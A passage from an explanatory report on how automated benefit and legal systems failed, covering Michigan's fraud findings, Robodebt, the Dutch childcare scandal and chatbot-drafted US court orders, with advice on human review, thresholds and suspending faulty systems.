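That review reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped. But a system clearly needs more than human involvement if 44% of the findings that went to an investigator are later reversed.

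Those failures appear to have resulted from policy. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) examines 6,872 early reversals of fraud findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed in March could appear to have earned money while on benefits. The agency said that most people in the reversed cases had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud.

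### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaging. Information Age explains that the software divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. A hypothetical claimant might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and truthfully report no income while on benefits. The software would average her income to A$500 a fortnight and treat her as having hidden earnings and owing money.

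Robodebt simply automated an unlawful method. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, found that its rules had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Calculating the average more accurately would have produced the same false debts.

Before Robodebt, officials treated mismatches with tax records only as a reason to investigate, and they checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. Under the scheme, staff could still stop a wrong notice, but their performance targets discouraged it, and recipients had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

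The 2014 legal warning was in advice to the Department of Social Services, but a different department was developing the scheme. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on at the time. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, nearly three years before the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. Tribunals also rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could keep averaging other people's incomes after losing a case.

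The scheme was also a budget measure, so stopping it meant giving up expected savings. By the end, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Mortgage Business puts the total of all the unlawful debts, including unpaid ones, at A$1.73 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Only the Dutch case involved a model that learned from data. The tax administration used it from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully scored applicants partly on whether they were Dutch nationals. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked these applications couldn't see why the model had scored them as high risk. They could examine the paperwork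 but had no way to tell that nationality had contributed to the score.

The model caused only part of the harm. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for a small error, such as an unpaid share of the childcare bill. A fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. A fair model would have spread the checks more evenly, but parents who had made small mistakes would still have faced ruinous debts.

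In March 2017 an internal legal adviser recommended compensating one group of parents, but managers didn't act on the memo. The National Ombudsman criticised these parents' treatment that August. The highest administrative court kept upholding full repayment until October 2019, which made the practice look lawful to the officials who applied it. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration.

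Because of these delays, a court ruling in the agency's favour is weak evidence that a system is working. An agency also needs to count complaints that describe the same problem and send them to someone outside the team that runs the system.

### Court orders drafted with chatbots

Two US federal courts had failures involving LLMs in 2025. Judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi described them in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both courts issued the drafts before completing their usual checks.

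Judge Neals's opinion misquoted earlier cases and misstated how some had ended. Judge Wingate's order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted a state law. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the documents. Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

The AI produced the false text, but it reached the public because nobody had checked it. An override rate wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the courts had no record of a recommendation for the judges to accept or reject. Lawyers with a reason to read every citation caught the errors quickly. A disability claimant without a lawyer would probably miss such errors, so the agency has to check a sample of citations itself.

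### When officials stop using the system

Officials may also stop using a tool. A 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot involved 61 Los Angeles caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used it, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Chen and colleagues report that use declined over time and varied between sites. Their summary gives no weekly figures, so the speed of the decline is unclear.

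In the pilot, use was higher at sites that processed clients quickly than at those that worked with them over a long period. The heaviest users were at sites where staff took part in training, managers kept encouraging staff and colleagues helped one another. These sites may have differed in other ways, so the pilot doesn't show that this support caused the higher use.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons why caseworkers didn't use the chatbot. Some needed it only once or twice a month and forgot about it. Others thought they already knew the answer, or preferred official websites. The chatbot couldn't list nearby shelters, and some caseworkers worried that its rules were out of date and wanted to see when Nava had last updated each answer. A reminder in the software that caseworkers already have open would help those who forget the chatbot,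 but the missing local information needs to be added to its content.

Short trials are a less reliable guide to a chatbot's long-term benefit when use declines. In the randomised experiment, caseworkers saw a suggestion beside every question, and their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. If they opened the chatbot for only one question in five at work, and gained as much on those questions, their overall accuracy would rise by about 4 points. The gain could be larger if they opened it mainly for hard questions.

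Feedback can also become misleading as people stop using a tool, because those who continue tend to be those who like it. The agency should ask former users why they stopped, and report accuracy for all cases, including those where nobody opened the tool.

### When to act, and who can stop the system

The right response depends on where errors are getting through.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Some officials miss errors that colleagues catch in similar cases | Retrain those officials |
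| Most officials miss the same error, although the evidence is in the file | Change the display |
| Errors are concentrated in one kind of case, such as files with handwritten notes | Stop using the system for those cases |
| The system applies an unlawful rule, or causes serious errors that nobody can yet confine to particular cases | Suspend the system |

The agency should set numerical thresholds before launch. Suppose it needs officials to catch at least 67% of errors, and they catch 42 of 60 planted ones. The confidence interval runs from 57% to 80%, so the agency can't yet tell whether officials meet the threshold and should plant more cases. If the whole interval were below 67%, it should act without waiting for another quarter's figures. A single confirmed case is enough to suspend a system if it shows that the rule itself is unlawful, because every similar case will have the same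 fault.

One named person should have the power to suspend the system immediately, without asking the supplier or the manager whose budget depends on its savings. This person needs a deputy, and must receive legal advice, complaints and tribunal decisions as well as the performance figures. The agency must also keep a tested way of working without the system. Otherwise, suspending it could stop payments to people who need them, and the person in charge may hesitate to suspend it when they should.

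Switching off a system doesn't repair its past decisions. The agency should first stop collecting disputed debts and restore benefits that it may have stopped wrongly. It can then use its stored records to find every case affected by the same version of the system or the same rule, including cases that an official signed. It should reopen these cases without waiting for appeals, since most of the people in Michigan's review had never appealed.

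People also need to know that software was involved. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* lists the Royal Commission's recommendations, which include a clear way to seek review, a plain-language explanation of how the automation works, and rules that independent experts can examine.

Affected people become harder to find as time passes. Michigan sent one woman notice of its new decision in 2016, and the letter came back as undeliverable. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that about 500 residents still hadn't collected refunds in 2019, more than three years after the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions. An agency should therefore check other public records for current addresses, try telephoning people, ask community organisations for help, and pay refunds automatically where it has valid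 bank details.
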